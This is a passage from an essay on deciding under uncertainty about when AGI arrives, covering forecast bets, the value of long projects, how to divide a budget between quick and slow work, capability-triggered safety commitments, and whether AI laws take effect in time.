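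Bets on AGI itself work badly because someone who expects AGI to make everyone rich, or to kill them, gains little from winning \$1,000 when it arrives. A commenter on the 2023 dialogue, who put the risk of a large AI catastrophe in the next few years at perhaps 5%, was willing to hear about any bet that was "net-positive for me". Refusing the usual kind of bet is therefore weak evidence that someone doesn't believe their own forecast.

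One solution is for the sceptic to pay first, handing over \$100 now in return for a larger sum from the believer in five years unless AGI has arrived. If both could earn 5% a year elsewhere, a sceptic who gives AGI a 10% chance would want at least \$142 back, and a believer who gives it 50% could offer up to \$255. Any sum in between looks good to both. But a believer who can borrow from a bank at 5% would owe it only \$128, and if AGI makes money worthless, that debt won't matter either. The believer may therefore prefer the bank, in which case the sceptic learns nothing from offering the bet.

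Bets on nearer milestones avoid this problem, since the winner can spend the money in a normal world. But they test only the nearer milestone, and one result is weak evidence of who forecasts better. In 2023 Kokotajlo gave AGI by 2027 a 50% chance and Erdil gave it 6%. If it doesn't arrive in time, the likelihood ratio will be only 1.9 in Erdil's favour (94% to 50%). If it does, the ratio will be 8.3 in Kokotajlo's favour (50% to 6%). Someone who calls an event unlikely usually wins the bet, but gains much less credit for it than someone who gave the event a much higher probability gains if it happens.

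### A specimen statement

The following statement is an illustration. The speaker is imaginary and the numbers are invented.

> *Illustration, late 2026.* By AGI I mean AI that can do any job people do entirely on a computer, as well as a good professional and for no more money, whether or not employers use it. Assuming that no government or company deliberately slows AI down, I give this a 10% chance by the end of 2030, 50% by the end of 2040 and 90% by the end of 2110. The remaining 10% includes the chance that it never happens. My own plans depend mostly on whether it happens by the end of 2033, which I give a 22% chance. I'm relying on two premises I can't prove, that AGI needs at least one more change in training methods as big as the one in 2024, and that spending on computing power will grow much more slowly after about 2030. I don't have a good argument about how many changes in training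 it will take. From the arguments alone, I would have said 15% for 2033, but I went up to 22% because Kokotajlo and Ord have studied this for much longer than I have and expect it sooner. My view depends most on whether, by the end of 2027, METR judges that AI agents can complete at least half of the week-long tasks that a leading AI company gives its own researchers, including tasks where they have to ask what someone meant. I think there's a 25% chance that they can. I'll raise my 2033 figure to 40% if they can and lower it to 16% if they can't.

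Readers can check that the last paragraph is consistent with the rest, because 0.25 × 40% + 0.75 × 16% = 22%. If the speaker had promised to raise the estimate to 40% after a success but keep it at 22% after a failure, the weighted average would be 26.5%, and the speaker should have given that figure at the start.

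## How should people and governments act before the question is settled?

Two people who agree on every probability can still choose different plans, because a plan's value also depends on how much it achieves if AGI arrives at each possible date. If P(t) is the chance that AGI arrives in year t, and V(t) is what the plan achieves in that case, its expected value is

Σ P(t) × V(t)

summed over all the years. The likeliest date contributes only part of the total. On Kokotajlo's curve, for example, the likeliest presidential term for AI that matches top experts is the next one, but it has only 35% of the probability. Someone who planned for that term alone would have nothing ready for an earlier arrival and would miss whatever a later one makes possible.

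### What is a five-year project worth?

In his essay for Forethought, Ord applies this reasoning to writing a book. He allows about five years to plan it, find a publisher, write it, get it published and wait another year or more for it to have an effect. He gives transformative AI a one in five chance of arriving in that time, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. Ord used to think there wasn't enough time to write another book after *The Precipice*, his book about existential risk. He now thinks he gave that argument too much weight.

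The loss is larger on shorter timelines. One reply under Ord's essay puts 50% on the full automation of AI research within five years. If that made the book useless, it would keep only half its value. A five-year project would then have to be twice as good as a quick alternative, whereas on Ord's figures it has to be only 1.25 times as good. (Automated research may come well before transformative AI, so the book might keep more than half.)

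These figures are for a project that produces all its benefits at once. Suppose instead that it produces the same benefit every year for ten years, starting in its sixth year, but stops if AGI arrives. If the yearly chance of AGI is constant and there is a 20% chance that it arrives in the first five years, the project keeps about 63% of its value. If that five-year chance is 50%, it keeps only 25%. People who found organisations or start new careers should use this calculation rather than Ord's, since most of what they hope to achieve comes long after year five.

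Ord still thinks many long projects are worthwhile. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he says that a five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its expected value, but that this hardly matters if it would otherwise do ten or a hundred times as much good. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI. His examples include Giving What We Can, which he and the philosopher Will MacAskill launched in 2009 to encourage people to donate to effective charities, and which more than 10,000 people have joined. But that project succeeded, and it began when AGI looked much further off, so it is weak evidence about a typical long project started in 2026.

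Some projects also keep part of their value if AGI arrives before they are finished. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that AI-assisted researchers could take up an incomplete research agenda. Without one, they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. This is a good reason to write down half-finished ideas, but only if people still direct the AI's work at that stage and have time to use the results. The argument applies much less to a political movement or a career in government, which an AI can't continue from someone's notes.

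### Which years matter most?

An essay on the blog Multiplier suggests asking when people will make the most important decisions about AI, instead of when AI will reach some level of ability. Some will come before AGI and others after it, so AGI's arrival isn't a simple deadline for making them.

The essay's example is a two-year master's degree in public policy that starts in January 2027. The degree makes the graduate 40% more effective each year from graduation until the end of 2036, and has no effect after that. If transformative AI were certain to arrive at the end of 2033, the student could work for seven years without the degree or five years with it. The two choices would be equally good, since 5 × 1.4 = 7.

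The essay then uses rough figures from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who expects 15% of the important decisions to come before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. Someone who starts work immediately works through the first three periods, which gives a score of 60. Someone who takes the degree misses the first period but is 1.4 times as effective in the next two, which gives a slightly higher score of 63.

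If work before 2029 does more good than later work, the result can reverse. Multiplier triples the weight of the first period and cuts the weight of the last to a third. The four periods then get about 44%, 24%, 19% and 13% of the total. Starting work immediately now scores 90, while the degree still scores 63.

The threefold weight came from a 2024 internal survey that asked a slightly different question, and according to the essay it may be completely wrong. But if nothing else changes, the degree stops being worthwhile once work before 2029 counts more than 1.2 times as much as later work. The student therefore has to decide whether early work deserves any extra weight, and a forecast of AGI can't settle that question.

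### Does early arrival deserve extra weight?

People who favor prioritizing work on early AGI usually argue first that if AGI arrives soon, few people will have worked on making it safe, so each of them will matter more. They argue that these people can also aim their work better, because they know which companies and countries are likely to build AGI, roughly how, and who will be in power. They also think an early arrival is probably more dangerous, which leaves more risk to reduce. According to the reply under Ord's essay, work aimed at an early date should remain fairly useful if AGI comes late, while work aimed at a late date tends to be less useful if AGI comes early.

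Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill, describes what these arguments leave out. The effective altruism community, which many people in AI safety belong to, has grown by 10–25% a year. At that rate, it would have 2.1 to six times its present resources in eight years. By then, people would also have better ideas about what to do. But more money and people would also arrive from elsewhere, so each person would matter less.

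Taylor and MacAskill also point out that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future would otherwise go well. Each of them estimated how good that future would be if companies fully automate AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. To do this, they each multiplied together their estimated chances of avoiding problems such as a handful of people seizing control of the world. On a scale where 1 is close to the best possible future, Taylor's results were 0.21, 0.27 and 0.14, and MacAskill's were 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043. (Taylor's published inputs for 2045 multiply to 0.16.) On these figures, cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would do as much good as cutting it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario.

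Taylor and MacAskill think researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well pass that test, and should concentrate on early arrival. Funders should aim closer to 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully in a year or two. People who want to improve the future in other ways should lean towards 2045, when humanity has a better chance of having avoided a takeover. Taylor and MacAskill say they could easily have put the dates in a different order on a different day, so their numbers don't settle the question. But the numbers do show that early work isn't necessarily more valuable just because early worlds are riskier.

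In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney describes a disagreement about whether AGI will go well, which may matter more than the date it arrives. Someone who thinks AGI will probably go well may expect most disasters to happen if it arrives unusually early, and will want to work on those early scenarios. Someone who thinks it will probably go badly may expect humanity to survive only if AGI comes late, and will want to prepare for a late arrival.

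Suppose an optimist and a pessimist both give AGI a 20% chance of arriving early and an 80% chance of arriving late. The optimist puts the risk of disaster at 40% if AGI is early and 5% if it is late, and thinks a new research team could cut either risk by a tenth. That is a reduction of four percentage points in the early case and half a point in the late one, so after weighting by probability, preparing for early AGI is twice as valuable. The pessimist puts the chance of survival at 1% if AGI is early and 40% if it is late, and thinks the team could raise either chance by a tenth. That is a gain of a tenth of a point in the early case and four points in the late one, so after the same weighting, preparing for late AGI is 160 times as valuable. The optimist should therefore fund work for early arrival and the pessimist work for late arrival, even though they agree about when AGI will arrive.

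In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Benson-Tilsen says that if AGI comes in five years, everyone dies, because nobody will have learned to make it safe by then. He wants people who can't help in that case to work on things that would help in twenty or fifty years, and his main example is enhancing human intelligence. He thinks that if only people with enhanced intelligence could make AGI safe, getting them a year sooner would be almost as valuable as delaying AGI by a year.

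Delaney thinks the reasons to focus on early arrival are a bit stronger and suggests planning around the 30th percentile of one's forecast. That percentile falls in early 2029 on Kokotajlo's curve and probably around 2033 on Ord's. The rule is convenient, but as Delaney admits, it again replaces the distribution with a single date. A student and a government adviser with the same forecast should often prepare for different parts of it.

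### Dividing a budget

No one has a good count of how much work is aimed at each possible arrival date. Ord thinks AI safety organisations are already hedging strongly against an early arrival and may even be betting on it, but he isn't sure. The Multiplier essay expresses doubt that the field's present division of effort is far from what the weighted figures imply.

Benson-Tilsen argues that funders could together spend too much on quick work even if everyone's forecast were correct and each funder's choice looked sensible. Suppose all funders agree that AGI will probably arrive within ten years, and each pays for the few projects at the top of the same list. A project that takes thirty years will get nothing, though it may deserve a small part of the total. People then stop proposing such projects because they don't expect funding, and funders see no good ones to support.

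This argument requires that extra money does less good as a project gets more of it. Suppose a funder has \$100 million. Quick projects help only if AGI arrives within five years, and slow projects only if it arrives later. In both groups, four times as much money does twice as much good. If p is the chance of early arrival and L is the extra weight on it, the best division is

quick spending / slow spending = (pL / (1 − p))²

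With Ord's 20% chance of early arrival and no extra weight on that case, only 6% of the money should go to quick projects. If early arrival gets three times the weight, the share rises to 36%. With a 50% chance, the share is 50% without the extra weight and 90% with it. The weight matters about as much as the forecast, though people argue about it far less.

The answer also depends on how much quick projects help if AGI comes late, and how much slow projects help if it comes early. In the 36% case, if quick projects also do half as much good when AGI comes late, their share rises to 61%. If slow projects keep a quarter of their value when AGI comes early, because AI-assisted researchers can use the unfinished results, the quick share falls to 29%. People who want to concentrate on early arrival are thus relying heavily on their claim that such work remains useful later, which is worth checking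 against past projects.

An individual usually can't divide a career this way. Ord recommends that people specialise while the community covers every plausible date. Someone at an AI company who can improve its safety practices this year should do that, and someone with a rare chance to build an institution over a decade shouldn't give it up because AI might arrive first. He also says people shouldn't avoid a long project just because they would feel like a "chump" if AI made it pointless, since the choice could still have been right.

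### Two mistakes in government

Ord thinks governments pay far too little attention to the possibility that transformative AI will arrive soon, and he describes two ways an official might misuse his advice about uncertainty.

One mistake is to use uncertainty to justify believing whichever credible date is most convenient. A minister hears that AGI could come next year or in twenty years, and chooses twenty because the current budget assumes it. Nobody can disprove that date, but the minister, like Ord's mayor beside the volcano, still has to prepare for an early one. An official who wants a crash programme and therefore chooses next year makes the same mistake.

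The second mistake is to wait until the uncertainty goes away. Waiting is sensible if the answer will arrive in time to use it, but Ord expects most of the uncertainty about AI to last until transformative AI is almost here. Suppose it takes three years to train inspectors and build secure testing facilities, and unmistakable evidence comes one year before AGI. A government that waits for that evidence is in effect choosing to have neither ready when AGI arrives, and will probably have to resort to something crude, such as an emergency ban.

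Acting before the evidence is in is also risky, because the measures may turn out to be useless or harmful. The International AI Safety Report, in which a panel of experts advises governments, calls this the "evidence dilemma". The dilemma is more serious for measures that are hard to reverse. A government can reassign inspectors it has trained much more easily than it can reopen an industry it has closed.

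Wiblin also pointed out to Ord that some officials privately expect AGI soon, yet this has almost no effect on what their institutions do. A better forecast won't help if nobody at these institutions has the authority to act on it.

### Plans that don't need an agreed date

Officials who can't agree on probabilities can still compare how their plans would perform under each set of estimates. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, developed a method for this called *robust decision making*. An analyst simulates each of the plans people favour in many possible futures, without first estimating how likely each future is, and finds the conditions in which a plan fails badly. The analyst then looks for a way to repair the plan and asks the people in charge whether the remaining failures are likely enough to worry about.

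The table gives a very small example using the \$100 million budget. It shows how much good three simple plans do, as a percentage of the best result possible on each view.

| Chance of arrival within five years | Extra weight on early arrival | All on quick projects | All on slow projects | Half on each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | 24% | 97% | 86% |
| 20% | Threefold | 60% | 80% | 99% |
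| 50% | None | 71% | 71% | 100% |
| 50% | Threefold | 95% | 32% | 89% |

Dividing the money equally is the best plan under only one of the four views, but it achieves at least 86% of the best plan's benefit under every view. Spending everything on quick projects or everything on slow ones can lose more than two-thirds of the possible benefit. A committee whose members held all four views could therefore agree on an equal division without anyone changing their mind. The method still requires judgement, because somebody has to choose which views to include. A member who was certain that AGI was fifty years away would consider half the budget wasted.

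Several policy groups have looked for *no-regrets* measures, worth taking whatever happens. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports on a meeting where two members of Congress, Bill Foster and Ted Lieu, joined outside experts to discuss such measures against misuse, the spread of dangerous AI, and loss of control over it. They also discussed warning signs of more general and autonomous AI. Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, compare six possible American strategies and conclude with several no-regrets steps that could come first. Hiring government staff who can test AI models is an obvious candidate, since they would be useful whether advanced AI arrives in 2028 or 2048.

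A measure can fairly be called "no-regret" if it is worth the money and attention even if advanced AI arrives on the latest credible date, and if it doesn't use up time that would be precious if AI arrives early. No measure is strictly free of regret, because the money and attention could have gone elsewhere.

Officials can also choose plans that leave them with more choices later. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to focus on avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AGI takes, and on keeping as many long-term options as possible. Their strategy aims neither to win a race to AGI nor to slow AGI down. That makes it attractive to people who disagree about when AGI will arrive, but people who think AGI is close and very dangerous will object that slowing it down is the most important option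 to keep.

Delaney thinks the value of keeping options open favours preparing for early AGI first. If AGI arrives late, there will be time to make a new plan, but someone who prepared for a late arrival can't get the lost years back if it comes early. The exception is work that needs many years in sequence, such as building a movement. If nobody starts that work now, the option gradually disappears without anyone deciding to give it up.

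Rehearsals are another cheap way to prepare. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of an exercise in which participants face an AI crisis and recommend a response to the president, with someone playing the national security adviser. Each scenario in the series is both an acute crisis and a signpost on a path to a world transformed by AI. Officials who have taken part may recognise the signpost sooner if it appears, though the exercise provides no evidence about when or whether it will.

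RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* gives a reason to rehearse unpleasant scenarios in particular. Policymakers could see many of the forces behind the Arab uprisings and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but they mostly failed to plan for the most challenging forms these events might take. That is a good argument for having a plan for AGI in 2028, but not for abandoning every plan that takes longer, because advice to prepare for the worst case isn't evidence that the worst case is more likely.

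### Commitments triggered by capabilities

People who disagree about when AI will become dangerous may still agree on what to do once it has dangerous abilities. A company or government can commit in advance to stronger security, outside inspection or a halt in development if a model passes a stated test. Suppose the measure would cost \$1 billion. A sceptic who sees a 5% chance of a model passing the test within ten years should expect to pay only \$50 million on average, and so has little reason to refuse. The expected cost rises to \$500 million for someone who sees a 50% chance, but that person also thinks the measure is ten times as likely to be needed.

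Such a commitment has to leave time to prepare. Suppose a safeguard takes a year to build and must be ready when AI can do software tasks that take a person a month of work, or 167 hours. If the length of the tasks AI can do doubles every four months, it will double three times in that year, so work on the safeguard has to start when AI can do tasks of about 21 hours, an eighth of 167. In May 2026, METR called its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and this trigger is already above that limit. If the trend is slower, the work would start earlier than necessary, but starting too early usually does less harm than starting too late.

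The test also has to be hard to dispute. The argument over "realistic" software tasks showed that two honest people can disagree about whether AI has met a condition. A company that loses money by admitting that a model has passed has an added incentive to exploit vague wording.

A company that commits to safeguards in advance can later change the commitment. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to what its models can do, is a well-known example of such a commitment. In a discussion on *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform*, one participant predicted that companies would revise these policies whenever a model was about to trigger a measure they didn't want. Another replied that Anthropic's employees don't see the policy as mere public relations, but mostly agreed that it was toothless, particularly where its criteria are subjective. Both could be right, since people can make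 a promise sincerely and still rewrite it when keeping it would mean falling behind a competitor.

A trigger is more credible if someone other than the company runs the test and changing the rule takes a long time. A law can meet both conditions, although a legislature can repeal it. Most current AI laws, however, take effect on a set date rather than when a trigger is met.

### Will the rules arrive in time?

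New York's law on frontier AI takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's duties for high-risk AI start to apply in December 2027, and Illinois will require audits of AI developers in 2028. Whether those dates are early enough depends on which forecast of AI timelines one uses.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Chance | By |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government, if nobody slows AI down | 33% | November 2027 |
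| Greenblatt | Full automation of AI research and development | 25% | September 2028 |
| Kokotajlo | An intelligence explosion that yields AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% | End of 2028 |
| Erdil | Same | About 20% | End of 2028 |
| Ord | Transformative AI | 10% | About early 2029 |
| Benson-Tilsen | AGI that can keep improving itself quickly | About 1% | 2030 |

Christiano forecasts a one in three chance that superintelligence will arrive while New York's law is the only one of the three in force. If Kokotajlo is right, the most important events may well happen while regulators are still learning to use their new powers. Benson-Tilsen would regard all three dates as early enough. The forecasts use different milestones, so the rows don't show exactly how much these people disagree, but the range is too wide for any single start date to satisfy all of them.

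RAND (2025), a study of Europe's readiness written with the Centre for Future Generations, gives 2030–2040 as a plausible window for AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work, but adds that the date could be earlier. That possibility should worry a European official who remembers only the window and concludes that the EU's duties take effect at least two years before they are needed.

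A rule can also be in force without covering the danger. The EU's high-risk duties mostly concern AI in areas such as hiring, education and credit. Even if they took effect a year earlier, they would do little about a company that used an unreleased model to automate its own research, the event that Greenblatt's and Kokotajlo's forecasts are about.

If AGI is late, laws written around today's companies and training methods could cover the wrong systems by the time it arrives. Ord points out that in 2035 other companies may be in the lead, AI may work differently, and China may have its own chip industry, partly because American export controls gave it thirteen years to build one. Unemployment may also have changed what voters want. He therefore recommends being less enthusiastic about measures that depend on the details of today's world. Legislators can allow for both early and late AGI by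 starting soon and requiring a review every two or three years.

Uncertainty about timelines also affects investment. Ord thinks building a European alternative to American AI would be pointless if transformative AI were two years away, but could be the most important thing to do if it were ten years away. A government can't expect a partly built project to deliver a proportional share of the benefit.

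### When no plan suits every date

After criticising the *AI 2027* model, titotal advised people to choose plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty about AI and to avoid any that could backfire badly. Someone who agreed with most of the technical criticism replied that in AI policy such plans may not exist, or may not be very good in any future. A person who expects AGI in a few years might take a job in state politics or try to work with the current administration. A person who expects it in thirty years might spend a decade acquiring expertise. Someone who does some of each may be ineffective no matter when AGI arrives.

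The budget example shows when this objection is right. An equal division did well there because each project's first million achieved more than its last. If every million achieved the same amount, the best plan would be to spend everything on one side. With early arrival weighted threefold, the money should all go to slow projects if the chance of early arrival is below 25%, and to quick projects if it is above. At a 50% chance, an equal division would achieve only 67% of the best result, instead of the 89% in the original example. And if projects need a minimum size to work, dividing the money could cause both to fail.

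This makes Ord's division of labour more attractive, because one person can specialise in state politics while another acquires expertise. But dividing labour doesn't help with choices a country can make only once. For those, a rough estimate of the probabilities is better than pretending to have a plan for every date.

The same reply to titotal argued that inaction is also a bet, that most people were doing too little about AI, and that saving less for a few years or putting off starting a family was a fair hedge.

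The reply's point about inaction is correct, but some of the choices it uses as examples are harder to undo than others. Saving less does harm if AGI comes late, and people who delay having children may find that they no longer can. A computer science student who leaves university to work on AI safety can probably go back. Before acting on a shaky forecast, people should ask how they would recover if it were wrong. They will often find a version of the plan that is easier to abandon.

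### What acting early can cost

A false alarm also harms other people, because the public may then stop listening to anyone who warns about AI. Officials may have used up money and political goodwill on measures that weren't yet necessary. Ord advises people not to say things now that would discredit them if AGI came late, and not to compromise their values to please whoever currently runs the leading companies and governments.

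Suppose an alarming campaign does 2 units of good if AGI comes early, but loses 1 unit of later influence if it doesn't. With a 20% chance of early arrival, the expected result is 0.4 − 0.8, a loss of 0.4. With a 50% chance, it is a gain of 0.5. People who expect AGI soon will therefore run campaigns that people with later forecasts consider harmful, and both groups will be acting reasonably given their own estimates. Campaigners who say "AGI could arrive by 2030, and we should prepare even though it may not" would lose much less credibility if it didn't arrive by then.

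### Do timelines matter to the decision at all?

One campaigner for an indefinite pause in the development of the most powerful AI thinks people spend far too much time on timelines. The campaigner argues that the risk has been too high and too close for at least two years, and that a strategy that changes with each new model is fragile. The campaigner has seen people abandon projects that might have peaked in 2029, spend months looking for something faster, and end up with something worse. They had treated their median date as a deadline, forgetting that a project does good before it peaks and that their own forecasts gave a 50% chance of a later date.

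Many decisions don't depend on the exact forecast, because some plans are worthwhile even if advanced AI is unlikely to arrive early. Someone who already has such a plan can stop reading about timelines.

But the campaigner's own proposal depends on a view about dates. Each year of a pause delays any benefits from the AI, so the case for starting one now is much stronger if AGI might otherwise arrive in 2028 than if it certainly won't arrive before 2075. "Too high and too close" is a rough timeline, and a sceptic could ask for the reasons behind it. The date matters even more to a funder choosing between a two-year and a twenty-year project, or to a legislator deciding when a law should take effect.
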